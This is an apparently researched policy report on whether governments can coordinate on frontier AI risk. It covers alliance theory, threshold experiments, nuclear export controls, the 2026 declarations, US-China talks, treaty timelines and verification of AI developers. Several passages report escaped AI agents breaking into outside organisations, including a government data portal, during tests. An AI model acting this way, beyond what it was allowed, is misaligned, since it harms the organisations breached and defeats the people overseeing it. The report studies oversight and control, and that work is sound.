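In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), the American political scientist Stephen Walt argued that states form alliances against the state that threatens them most, which is not always the strongest. A state looks more threatening if it has large resources, is close by, has forces suited to attack and seems to have aggressive intentions. Most of Walt's evidence came from the Middle East between 1955 and 1979, where governments joined forces against a threatening state much more often than they sided with it. When the danger was serious, they also accepted allies whose ideology they disliked.

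Loss of control over AI only partly fits this theory. An escaped system could reach any country with an internet connection, so Walt would count it as close to every country, but there is no enemy government to deter. Ministers would have to restrain companies that pay taxes and supply the armed forces, and some may fear a rival state more than an escaped AI system.

States that agree a danger exists must also decide who will pay to reduce it. As with carbon cuts in Nordhaus's example, a country that tests models thoroughly bears the whole cost but shares the benefit. The economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser found in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) that NATO's larger members spent a greater share of their income on defence than the smaller ones. A large ally gains so much from its own army that it will keep one even if the small allies contribute little, and the small allies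 know this. Small countries could similarly leave model testing to the United States and Britain, but they would then have no protection if Washington lost interest.

### Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested whether fear of a common loss can overcome this temptation. In *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), they put 400 students at a German university into 40 groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at 10 cents each and the next ten at €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each of the ten players. If the group bought fewer chips than a set threshold, every player lost a much larger sum. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged contributions, but the pledges were not binding.

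| Threshold | Loss for each player | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 150 chips | €15 | At least eight groups in ten avoided the loss |
| 150 chips | Between €10 and €20 | At least eight groups in ten avoided the loss |
| Between 100 and 200 chips | €15 | Almost no group avoided the loss |
| Between 100 and 200 chips | Between €10 and €20 | Almost no group avoided the loss |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss had little effect on cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold ruined it. This difference comes from what one player gains by contributing a little less.

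Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 150 chips. An equal share is 15 chips, which costs €6. A player who expects the other nine to buy their share would lose €15 by holding back, so it pays to contribute. The players mainly need to trust one another to buy an equal share.

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. Above 100, each extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to each player, or 20 cents with the 5-cent payment. The group as a whole gains €2 from a chip that costs €1, so it should buy all 200. But the player who pays the €1 gets back only 20 cents. If nobody buys the expensive chips, the total cannot rise above 100, so a selfish player has no reason to buy even the cheap ones.

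The groups that did not know the threshold still talked about cooperating, but their members proposed more than they pledged and pledged more than they gave. In a follow-up experiment published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range in which the threshold could lie, and cooperation often recovered once the range was small enough.

Frontier AI is much closer to the uncertain case. Nobody knows how capable a model must be before losing control of it would be catastrophic, or how much testing would prevent that. The EU's threshold of 10^25 training calculations is not a known point of danger. The leaders who signed the September call mentioned capability thresholds without defining any. A government that delays its testing law by a year can therefore hope that the delay did no harm.

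Cooperation may be harder on AI than in the experiment in one respect. A student who gave more could make up for one who gave less, but extra testing in one country would not make a careless laboratory in another any safer. Governments do have tools that the students lacked, such as laws and trade penalties. The experiment also suggests that the scientific panels and testing institutes could make governments more willing to contribute by providing better evidence about where the danger begins.

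### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. The test gave countries that sold nuclear technology clear evidence that a customer could use it to build a bomb.

The United States approached the other main suppliers: Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany. It chose them for what they could sell, even though the Soviet Union was its main enemy and France had refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India and the other buyers were not invited. The seven suppliers met secretly in London in the spring of 1975 and had agreed common guidelines by January 1976, 20 months after the explosion. Under the guidelines, an exporter would sell listed items only if the buyer promised not to use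 them for explosives and let international inspectors check them. The group grew to 15 members and published its guidelines in 1978.

The shock did not bring suppliers to agree on the question with the most money at stake. The United States and several others wanted to sell only to countries that opened all their nuclear facilities to inspectors. France and West Germany, which stood to make valuable sales, refused. In June 1975, during the talks, West Germany agreed to sell Brazil plants for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, the two main routes to a bomb. The guidelines called only for restraint in selling such equipment. The group held no full meeting between 1978 and 1991. Members accepted the stricter inspection condition in 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme.

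The Nuclear Suppliers Group, as it became known, still decides by consensus and now has 48 members. In 2008 the United States asked for an exemption that would let India buy civilian nuclear technology without opening all its nuclear facilities to inspection, which the group normally requires. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that objected. Any of them could have blocked the exemption, but they gave way under American pressure. India applied to join in 2016, but the consensus rule has kept it out. China has led the opposition, on the grounds that India has not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

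This history gives some hope for AI, because two bitter rivals agreed on export rules within two years. However, the suppliers feared what their customers might do, and the customers bore much of the burden. With frontier AI, much of the danger comes from companies in the countries that would have to write the rules. The closer parallel would be an agreement between the United States and China to keep the most dangerous models from terrorists and other states.

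### The incidents of 2026 and the two declarations

Hugging Face disclosed the attack by runaway agents on 16 July. Two weeks later Anthropic said its models had also breached outside organisations during tests. OpenAI acknowledged other break-ins, including one at an Australian government data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The leaders' call for control of frontier models appeared on 21 September, 67 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and the Paris text followed 49 days after that.

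The wording of both declarations suggests that the incidents mattered. Before making any demands, the leaders referred to AI systems gaining unauthorised access. In Paris, developers promised to be able to shut models down "including during training and internal use", according to Government.nl's copy. This promise fits attacks that began in tests, before customers had used the models. The signatories also wanted to share information about "AI control incidents", which would have seemed rather theoretical a year earlier.

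But in the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the leaders also cited warnings from scientists and executives that AI development could outpace the ability to manage its risks. Amodei had called for a slower pace nine days earlier, with support from Altman. Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, gave a third reason, quoted in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026). When a radio interviewer asked what a call would change, he conceded that the question was fair. He said governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic tool, because a few companies in a few countries controlled the leading research.

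The warnings are hard to separate from the incidents, since Amodei wrote after a summer of break-ins, some by his own company's models. The effect of the UN calendar is easier to assess, and it probably explains the date of the call better than the attack does. World leaders gather in New York every September, and Finland and Norway launched the call at UN headquarters. WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency, reported that the UN's scientific panel released a brief on the loss of human control the same day. The Security Council discussed AI two days later.

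ABC Color describes the Paris meeting as a continuation of the contacts between politicians and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, a month before Hugging Face's disclosure. Macron might well have held a similar meeting without the incidents. Most plausibly, existing plans brought the leaders together, and the incidents gave them more to say about testing and shutdown.

Australia should be a useful case, because agents entered one of its government's systems. It signed the September call and later agreed to its AI dialogue with China. But Prime Minister Anthony Albanese explained Australia's work on AI standards mainly by its wish to shape the technology and benefit from it, according to UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制*, a Taiwanese report.

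### Different coalitions, different threats

Governments that speak of an AI threat do not all mean the same one.

| Coalition | Main threat | Sign of it |
|---|---|---|
| September call and Paris declaration | Loss of control and misuse | Demands for testing, incident reports and shutdown |
| Pax Silica | Dependence on China for supplies, and theft of technology | Plans for trusted suppliers and protected infrastructure |
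| WAICO | Exclusion from advanced AI | Emphasis on access and training |
| Joint middle-power projects | Dependence on either superpower | Plans for shared models and computing power |
| US-China incident channel | An AI accident that grows into a crisis between the two | A direct line between governments |

Pax Silica fits Walt's theory best, although its members avoid naming an enemy. Their San Francisco Declaration calls for reducing excessive dependencies through trusted supply chains, according to Anews. China is the dominant supplier of many of the minerals they need. Countering this threat requires little self-restraint from the members' AI companies, which may help explain why the group has grown so quickly.

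Many WAICO members worry instead about being denied access to technology. At the Security Council in September, Pakistan, a WAICO founder, warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) interprets this as criticism of American export controls and of rules that would favour a few top models.

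People can draw opposite conclusions from the same attack. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his staff had tried to defend the company with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them. They used an open Chinese model instead. Roytburg reports that Delangue saw a greater danger in a few companies and countries controlling AI. At the same session, Amodei asked for a ban on AI-made biological weapons, ways for governments to verify one another's promises, and a global alert system. More incidents may therefore strengthen rival coalitions instead of bringing them together.

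### The US-China channel and dialogue

The United States and China are the best test of whether a shared threat can overcome rivalry. The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of American administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

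Trump and Xi revived the idea of a dialogue on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack, so the summer's incidents cannot explain why the dialogue began. China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the United States issued no matching statement at the time. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that the two sides signed nothing on guardrails.

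A shared threat may explain why the US and China agreed to set up an emergency channel for AI. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The Americans proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent named runaway agents as one of the main risks on which the two sides should find common ground, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026). At their Washington summit days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up both the channel and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's wording.

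A different scare may have prompted the channel. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, retells a CNN report of 18 September about an AI chatbot that American military analysts used in the spring. The chatbot's output wrongly indicated that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft had already taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst rejected that output. Neither government has connected this episode to the channel, and Huxiu infers the link from the order of the dates. If the story is accurate, the episode would be a more direct reason for a hotline than an attack on a company's servers.

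The governments also had reasons to agree that were unrelated to AI. The same summit advanced a plan for lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and both leaders wanted it to succeed. The channel committed them to little at that stage. According to InfoCom, they had not set a starting date, defined the incidents it would cover or decided what information each side would share.

Commentators suggested what a serious November round of AI talks between China and the United States needed to settle. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, proposed that the two sides should agree on how to grade risks, which incidents to report and how quickly. It also called for consequences for a government that failed to report. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, wanted the talks to move on to what developers must do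 before they release a system.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told reporters that at least minimal safeguards would be good. Asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

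The next day Bessent was more specific, telling the broadcaster CNBC that both leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the two governments left this agreement out of their written statements, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that by 28 November neither side had explained how it would work.

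The rivalry between the United States and China continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. Bessent said afterwards that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. At the APEC summit, Trump promised not to allow any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). UDN reported that officials had meanwhile set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November.

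Asia Society's explanation has less to do with political will. In both the United States and China, the officials with authority are not the ones who understand frontier models. The American testing centre can only make recommendations. In April the White House forced out its new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing evaluations for the time being. China has no agency with clear power to judge frontier risks. Fear may persuade the two presidents to open a channel, but they would still need qualified officials to run it.

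The American and Chinese armed forces have a more developed arrangement. Their working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in early November. Later that month, naval officers met in Shanghai to review written rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and they chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Even established military contacts can fail in a crisis. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

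### Evidence of a change in commitments

Governments that sign a declaration after an incident may be frightened, or they may just want to be seen to respond. To tell which, researchers would need to look for actions that require governments to give something up.

The incident channel could show whether fear of a crisis has changed what officials are willing to do. Suppose an American company's AI agents entered a Chinese network and the press had not found out. Telling Beijing would embarrass the company and reveal a weakness to a rival. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that it is unclear how either government would currently assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A prompt warning from officials in a case like this would be strong evidence that fear of a crisis had made them more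 willing to share information.

A broader test would be whether national laws changed after the incidents. Schwab and colleagues recorded the AI rules of 20 jurisdictions in June and July 2026, just as the first incidents were becoming public. Repeating the search in the summer of 2027 would show which governments had since required developers to test their models. New laws in countries that signed the September call would not prove that the incidents were the cause, because those governments may have been more willing from the start. Researchers should also compare countries whose own systems had been entered by agents, such as Australia, with similar countries where this had not happened.

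Earlier drafts would help show whether the duties on testing, shutdown and incident reporting predate the attacks. Some governments were already preparing AI laws before July, and French officials presumably had plans for a follow-up to Évian. If those papers already contained the duties, the attacks probably changed little. If officials added the duties afterwards, set deadlines and found money for inspectors, the case that the threat brought states to agree would be much stronger.

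## Whether these bodies can act in time

Even when a threat frightens governments into agreeing, they need time to write a rule and put it into practice. Kao, ASEAN's secretary-general, said in July 2026 that most institutions could not keep up with AI's "breakneck pace". Response time is the time from a proposal or incident to an agreed text, plus the time from that text to a rule in operation.

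### How long each text took

The table counts a text as agreed when governments formally adopted, signed or launched it. First use means the first time someone applied the text to AI developers or, for a new body, the day it started work. The table is current as of early December 2026.

| Text | Proposed | Agreed | In force | First use | Proposal to text | Text to first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
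| Hiroshima code (7 states, voluntary) | May 2023 | October 2023 | Not needed | February 2025 | 5 months | 15 months |
| EU AI Act (27 states, binding) | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2024 | August 2026 | 37 months | 27 months |
| Council of Europe convention (57 states in the talks, binding) | April 2022 | May 2024 | Not yet | None | 25 months | Over 30 months so far |
| ASEAN AI Safety Network (11 states, voluntary) | January 2025 | October 2025 | Not needed | None | 9 months | Over 13 months so far |
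| ASEAN digital agreement (11 states, binding) | September 2023 | November 2026 | Due May 2027 | None | 38 months | At least 6 months |
| WAICO agreement (29 states at first, binding) | July 2025 | July 2026 | Unconfirmed | None | 12 months | Over 4 months so far |
| September call (20 states, voluntary) | Unknown | September 2026 | Not needed | None | Unknown | Over 2 months so far |
| Paris declaration (9 states, voluntary) | June 2026 at the earliest | November 2026 | Not needed | None | 5 months at most | About 1 month so far |

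Some of the starting dates are uncertain. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Norway's prime minister told the newspaper VG that he and Finland's president launched the September call in response to concerns from AI companies. He gave no date for the first draft. The table's entry for Paris is based on the assumption that work began no earlier than the G7 lunch in Évian.

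The four binding texts took 28 months on average. WAICO's agreement was the quickest, probably because it requires so little of its members, but it still took longer than any voluntary text with a known starting date.

Whether a text is binding seems to affect how long it takes to agree more than the number of states does. ASEAN offers the best comparison, because the same governments wrote both voluntary and binding texts by consensus. They took nine months for the voluntary network and 38 for the binding digital agreement, though partly because the agreement covers much more. ASEAN, with 11 members, was the smallest group to negotiate a binding text and also the slowest, taking 13 months longer than the 57 states that negotiated the Council of Europe's convention.

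The eight texts can't rule out that larger groups take longer to agree, though. Blake and Payton found that large organisations usually avoid unanimity, so their voting rules may prevent delays that extra members would otherwise cause. Opt-in texts also avoid such delays, because their organisers don't have to persuade anyone who is reluctant.

Two governments can also be slow to act. Eight weeks after the United States proposed its incident channel to China, the channel still wasn't operating, and the governments relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters' sources, as summarised by VOA.

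### From an agreed text to a working rule

Voluntary texts lose much of their speed advantage once somebody has to carry them out. The scheme for companies to report on the Hiroshima code came 15 months after the code itself. ASEAN's safety network appears not to have started yet, although Malay Mail (2025) reported that Kao expected it by early 2026. ASEAN's leaders kept the negotiation short partly by postponing difficult questions, such as who would pay.

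Legislators intended much of the AI Act's 27-month delay, to give companies time to prepare. Other delays had more to do with the diplomatic calendar. ASEAN's digital talks reached a "substantial conclusion" on 24 October 2025, according to The Star's *Asean set to sign digital economy agreement in 2026* (2025). The text was ready in May 2026, but signing had to wait for a ministers' meeting in November. Lawyers may have used some of those six months to check the text. If governments had let ambassadors sign in May, the agreement could have taken effect months earlier.

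A regulator with legal powers can be slow too. The European Commission, whose powers began in August, questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped models 113 days after Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked. Leaders launched the September call in little more than half that time, which is still a long time if similar agents are running.

### What AI models gained during the negotiations

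METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the pace of AI progress by models' "time horizon". This is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

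The next table uses the leading model that METR had measured near the start and end of each set of talks. For the two European texts, which negotiators finished before the recent acceleration, it uses METR's longer-run trend of a doubling about every seven months. Over the AI Act's 37 months, that trend gives growth of 2^(37/7), or about 39-fold.

| Negotiation | Horizon near the start | Horizon near the end | Growth |
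|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code | 3.5 minutes | 3.5 minutes | None measured |
| ASEAN AI Safety Network | 1 hour | 3.6 hours | 3.6 times |
| WAICO agreement | 3.6 hours | At least 16 hours | At least 4.5 times |
| ASEAN digital agreement | 3.5 minutes | At least 16 hours | At least 270 times |
| Council of Europe convention | Trend only | Trend only | About 12 times |
| EU AI Act | Trend only | Trend only | About 39 times |
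| September call and Paris declaration | At least 16 hours | No reliable figure | Unknown |

These figures are rough. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and a model that fails half the time is not dependable. A correction in March 2026 lowered the results for recent models by up to 20 per cent, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. A horizon 12 times as long doesn't make a model 12 times as dangerous. The AI Act's multiple is large mostly because models went from seconds of work to minutes, which may matter less than the proportionally smaller jump from a morning's work to two full days during the WAICO talks.

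The harm from delay depends on how a rule is written. A threshold set at a fixed amount of training computation can become outdated while the text is still in legal and translation review, whereas a duty to test every model before release continues to apply as new models appear.

### Silence procedures, delegation and triggers

Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, told a conference in Singapore in October 2026 that governments could not hand cybersecurity to slow-moving international institutions. At the same conference, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said ad hoc arrangements were not good enough for sharing incident reports, according to the Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. Both can be right, since some international bodies in other fields can act quickly under standing rules.

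The simplest way for a body to decide without meeting is a silence procedure. The chair sends every member a text with a deadline, and the text passes unless someone objects in time. In March 2020, when the pandemic stopped it from meeting, the UN General Assembly adopted such a procedure with a deadline of at least 72 hours. Within a week it had passed a resolution on international cooperation against the virus. A rival Russian text failed in the same week because several states objected. Silence procedures remove the wait for a meeting, but any government can still block a decision.

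Governments can go further by agreeing on a duty and delegating the technical details to an office. The AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission change the level of training computation above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. Blocking the change takes either a majority of the Parliament's members or a qualified majority in the Council, so a single government cannot stop it, as one could under an ordinary silence procedure.

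A threshold can also trigger a meeting, as the leaders proposed in September for AI capabilities. Public health has a similar trigger. A government that finds an outbreak of possible international concern has 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO), whose head can then call an emergency committee of experts. The committee met over the new coronavirus on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split on whether it was an international emergency. It met again on 30 January and advised that it was, and the WHO declared one that day. The trigger quickly produced a meeting and a warning, but it could not make governments act, and many did little until March.

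### How the Montreal Protocol tightens its limits

Parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers through an "adjustment", which binds all of them without new ratification. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

A party starts an adjustment by proposing a new limit, drawing on the treaty's regular scientific and technical assessments. The secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before they meet. There they try to reach consensus, and can vote if they fail. Under the original rules, adopting an adjustment by vote required a two-thirds majority of the parties voting, and those in favour had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. An adjustment takes effect six months after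 the depositary notifies the parties, unless they choose another date.

The parties used this procedure in London in June 1990. The original treaty required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans, by mid-1998. Scientists had since linked the Antarctic ozone hole to these chemicals, and halving their use was clearly not enough. The parties adjusted the limits to require cuts of 50 per cent by 1995 and 85 per cent by 1997, and a complete phase-out by 2000.

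At the same meeting they adopted an amendment that added other chemicals, including the solvent methyl chloroform, and set up a fund for developing countries. The adjustment took effect on 7 March 1991, just over eight months after the meeting. The amendment needed 20 ratifications and took effect on 10 August 1992, more than 25 months after the meeting. The same governments agreed to both on the same day, so the 17-month difference comes almost entirely from ratification.

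The procedure was fast only because governments had already spent years setting up the treaties behind it. They had signed a framework convention on the ozone layer in March 1985, and the Protocol took effect nearly four years later. Adjustments are also easier because they change a quantity officials can measure, such as tonnes of a chemical. AI has no measure that tracks danger as well. Training computation is easy to state, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less of it.

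The old voting rule would also work badly for AI. If it measured computing power instead of chemical consumption, the United States, with roughly 75 per cent of the computing power, could block any adjustment alone. The Protocol's parties have since dropped the consumption test and now require separate majorities among developing and developed countries. Under that rule, the United States could not block an adjustment by itself, so it might decide not to join.

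### What the AI bodies have and could adopt

The European Union has the most of these devices. The Commission has power over thresholds, and developers must notify it within two weeks of a model reaching the level for systemic risk. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. The Union has less need for an adjustment procedure because its regulations don't go through national ratification.

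Every party to the Council of Europe's convention must accept an amendment before it takes effect, so the treaty will become harder to change as more states join. Once the treaty is in force, its conference of parties could still issue new guidance without an amendment.

ASEAN could do more than it does. Its Charter requires consensus, but members can reach it without a meeting, so ministers could approve the safety network's plans by a silence procedure. They could also let the network's staff update shared test methods without asking each time. ASEAN's leaders can meet at short notice, as they did by video in April 2020 to discuss the pandemic. An adjustment procedure would not help yet, because ASEAN has no binding limits on AI to adjust.

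The African Union's leaders can hold an extraordinary summit if two thirds of the members agree. WAICO's council could probably write a silence procedure into its working rules, but its founding agreement sets no safety limits for the council to tighten. The G7 has no charter to amend, so its leaders could adopt any of the informal devices immediately. They already rely on the OECD to run the questionnaire on the Hiroshima code.

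In their declaration, as published on Government.nl, the Paris signatories call rapid alert systems "essential", but they promise only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", with no deadline. They could already name duty officers, agree which incidents count as serious and promise to hold a call within 24 hours of an alert. The September signatories could add a few rough, provisional capability thresholds and correct them after the first false alarm.

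A stronger option would be a new treaty with adjustable limits. In September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, The Straits Times reports. Governments negotiating such a treaty could include a procedure for adjusting its limits from the start, which would be far easier than adding one later. Based on the record so far, they would still need at least a year or two to agree on the text and longer to ratify it.

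### The case for going slowly

Lawmakers can catch mistakes during slow negotiations. If the Union had passed the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act in 18 months, Europe's new AI law would have placed no duties on the developers of ChatGPT. The delay gave the Parliament time to ask for such duties.

Fast decisions can do damage too. The US ban on exporting Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 was among the quickest government actions on frontier AI that year, and it cut off allies without warning. The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change but nobody knows what harm it will do, and by the time the harm is clear, the technology is hard to change. Governments that regulate frontier models early will therefore sometimes regulate the wrong thing.

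More time also lets smaller states consult their own experts and businesses, which may make them more willing to carry out what they signed. But there is little evidence for this. The Council of Europe spent 25 months on its convention, and none of its member states had ratified it by late October 2026.

These arguments justify time that governments spend thinking, consulting or correcting a draft, but not months of waiting for a summit. They also apply mainly to rules that are hard to reverse, such as a ban on a type of model. A mistaken incident alert wastes only an afternoon of officials' time, so a body has little reason to delay sending alerts.

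### A timed exercise

An unannounced exercise would be better evidence of whether these bodies can act in time than the dates of past texts. Organisers would give several bodies the same invented incident, such as an AI agent that escapes during a test in one member state and enters hospital networks in two others. They would record how long each body took to warn every member, agree on what had happened and get an instruction to the developer. They would also count errors, such as blaming the wrong company or shutting down a harmless system, because a body that responds quickly but makes such errors has not shown that it can act both quickly and safely.

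Such exercises already exist for ordinary cyberattacks. National response teams from ASEAN countries have held a joint drill every year since 2006, and the EU's cybersecurity agency has run a large exercise roughly every two years since 2010. Either exercise could add an AI incident without a new agreement. The organisers should set the pass mark beforehand, based on how quickly agents spread in earlier attacks, and repeat the exercise on a weekend.

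If ASEAN's voluntary arrangements reached a developer as quickly as the EU's legal powers did, the years Europe took to make its law would look less important for emergencies. If the EU were much faster, or if only the EU got the developer to comply, supporters of binding law would have good evidence that a slowly negotiated law can make a quick response possible. If every body took weeks, governments would do better to work on contact points and deadlines before negotiating another declaration.

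## Whether members can inspect AI developers without losing sovereignty

A quick alert is of limited use if nobody outside the developer can check it. Verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others keep it, would make this possible, but it would also bring foreign officials or their instruments close to very valuable software and to computers that armies and intelligence agencies may use. A sovereign state decides who may inspect and judge people on its territory. It gives up a little of that control when its experts share test results with foreign colleagues, and far more when foreign inspectors can enter a laboratory.

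### What inspectors would need to see

Suppose states agree that no developer may release a frontier model until tests show that it will not help someone make a biological weapon. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking into four tasks. Inspectors confirm that the developer trained the model as declared and that the reported test results are genuine. They also confirm that the developer has accounted for all the work in its known data centres, and that nobody is using a hidden one. Without the last two checks, a developer could submit a harmless model and train a dangerous one in secret.

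These tasks need four kinds of access, and each exposes something different.

| Access to | What inspectors could learn | Secrets at risk | Conflict with non-interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Whether a model has dangerous abilities and working safeguards | The model itself; governments' classified test questions | Small if the home government agrees |
| Computing facilities | How many chips are there and how heavily the developer uses them | Military or intelligence work on the same machines | Large, because foreign officials work on a member's territory |
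| Training records | How the developer made the model, and with what data and computing power | The company's methods | Moderate; larger if a state must order disclosure |
| Incident reports | What went wrong and who else is in danger | Unrepaired flaws in company and government networks | Large if the body publicly blames a member |

The tests used to inspect AI models can themselves be state secrets. Asia Society describes an American executive order of June 2026 that set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The test is classified because a public pass mark could reveal the government's own abilities. Developers may volunteer a model for up to 30 days before release. American nuclear laboratories have also tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024. Foreign inspectors could not read those tests' questions without learning something about nuclear weapons,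 so they would have to trust the Americans' results or write their own questions.

According to CNA, the scientists who called in October for an international body want it to keep, and eventually publish, a registry of serious incidents. ASEAN governments avoid criticising one another openly, so they would probably find a confidential registry much easier to accept.

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to collect evidence. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like electricity use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

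The sensors would let inspectors compare the calculations a data centre performed with those its developer declared. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 calculations a second, performs about 3.1 × 10^25 calculations if it runs at 40 per cent of capacity for 90 days. If the developer has declared jobs that add up to 2 × 10^25, it still has to explain 1.1 × 10^25, which is enough to train a model above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. But if the inspectors know only that the chips ran at between 35 and 45 per cent of capacity, the total could be wrong by about 0.4 × 10^25 in either direction, and a smaller job could stay hidden.

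Most of this technology is not ready. Baker and colleagues expect determined cheats to get around the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress. Whistleblower schemes and interviews could start much sooner, but they work only if someone who knows about a violation is willing to reveal it or lies unconvincingly when interviewed.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would begin with remote, encrypted monitoring, and governments might later let its auditors into data centres. This order makes sense politically, but remote monitoring relies on the least mature technology.

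### Joint testing by AI institutes

Governments give up the least sovereignty when their experts test models together and each government decides for itself what to do with the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science works this way. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A year later they renamed it and made Britain its coordinator, according to the British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

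The members agree on methods much as scientists do, by running the same tests, comparing notes, and recording where they agree and disagree. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists eight areas of consensus. For example, testers should state their purpose before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and consider different languages. One of the five open questions was how much testers should publish. Canada's institute has since argued for as much openness as possible, except for material such as weapons-related test questions and techniques for defeating safeguards. By July 2026 the members had finished their first guidance document, which is for independent evaluators (UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)).

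The network has published the results of three joint exercises.

| Exercise | Models | Design | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Three institutes ran tests of mathematics and reading; the American one also tested 14 languages | Small differences in method changed the scores |
| February 2025 | Two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Safety questions in ten languages, plus hacking tasks | Human reviewers found mistakes in automated grading |
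| July 2025 | Open and closed models, unnamed | About 1,500 agent tasks on fraud and data leaks in nine languages, plus hacking tasks | Agents behaved less safely than chatbots had in earlier tests |

The first exercise is the most useful for anyone writing a treaty limit, because the teams got different scores for the same model. On school mathematics problems, Singapore's team first measured 89.9 per cent accuracy, while the American and British teams measured around 95 or 96 per cent. The teams shared their code and traced the gap to how their software read the answers and to limits on answer length. Singapore's figure then rose to 96.2 per cent. On the reading test, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported scores of 82.7 from the American team, 77.5 from Singapore's and 73.3 from the British, mainly because the Americans had written more detailed instructions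 for the model. A treaty banning models that scored above 80 would have banned this one based on the American result, but not on the British or Singaporean results.

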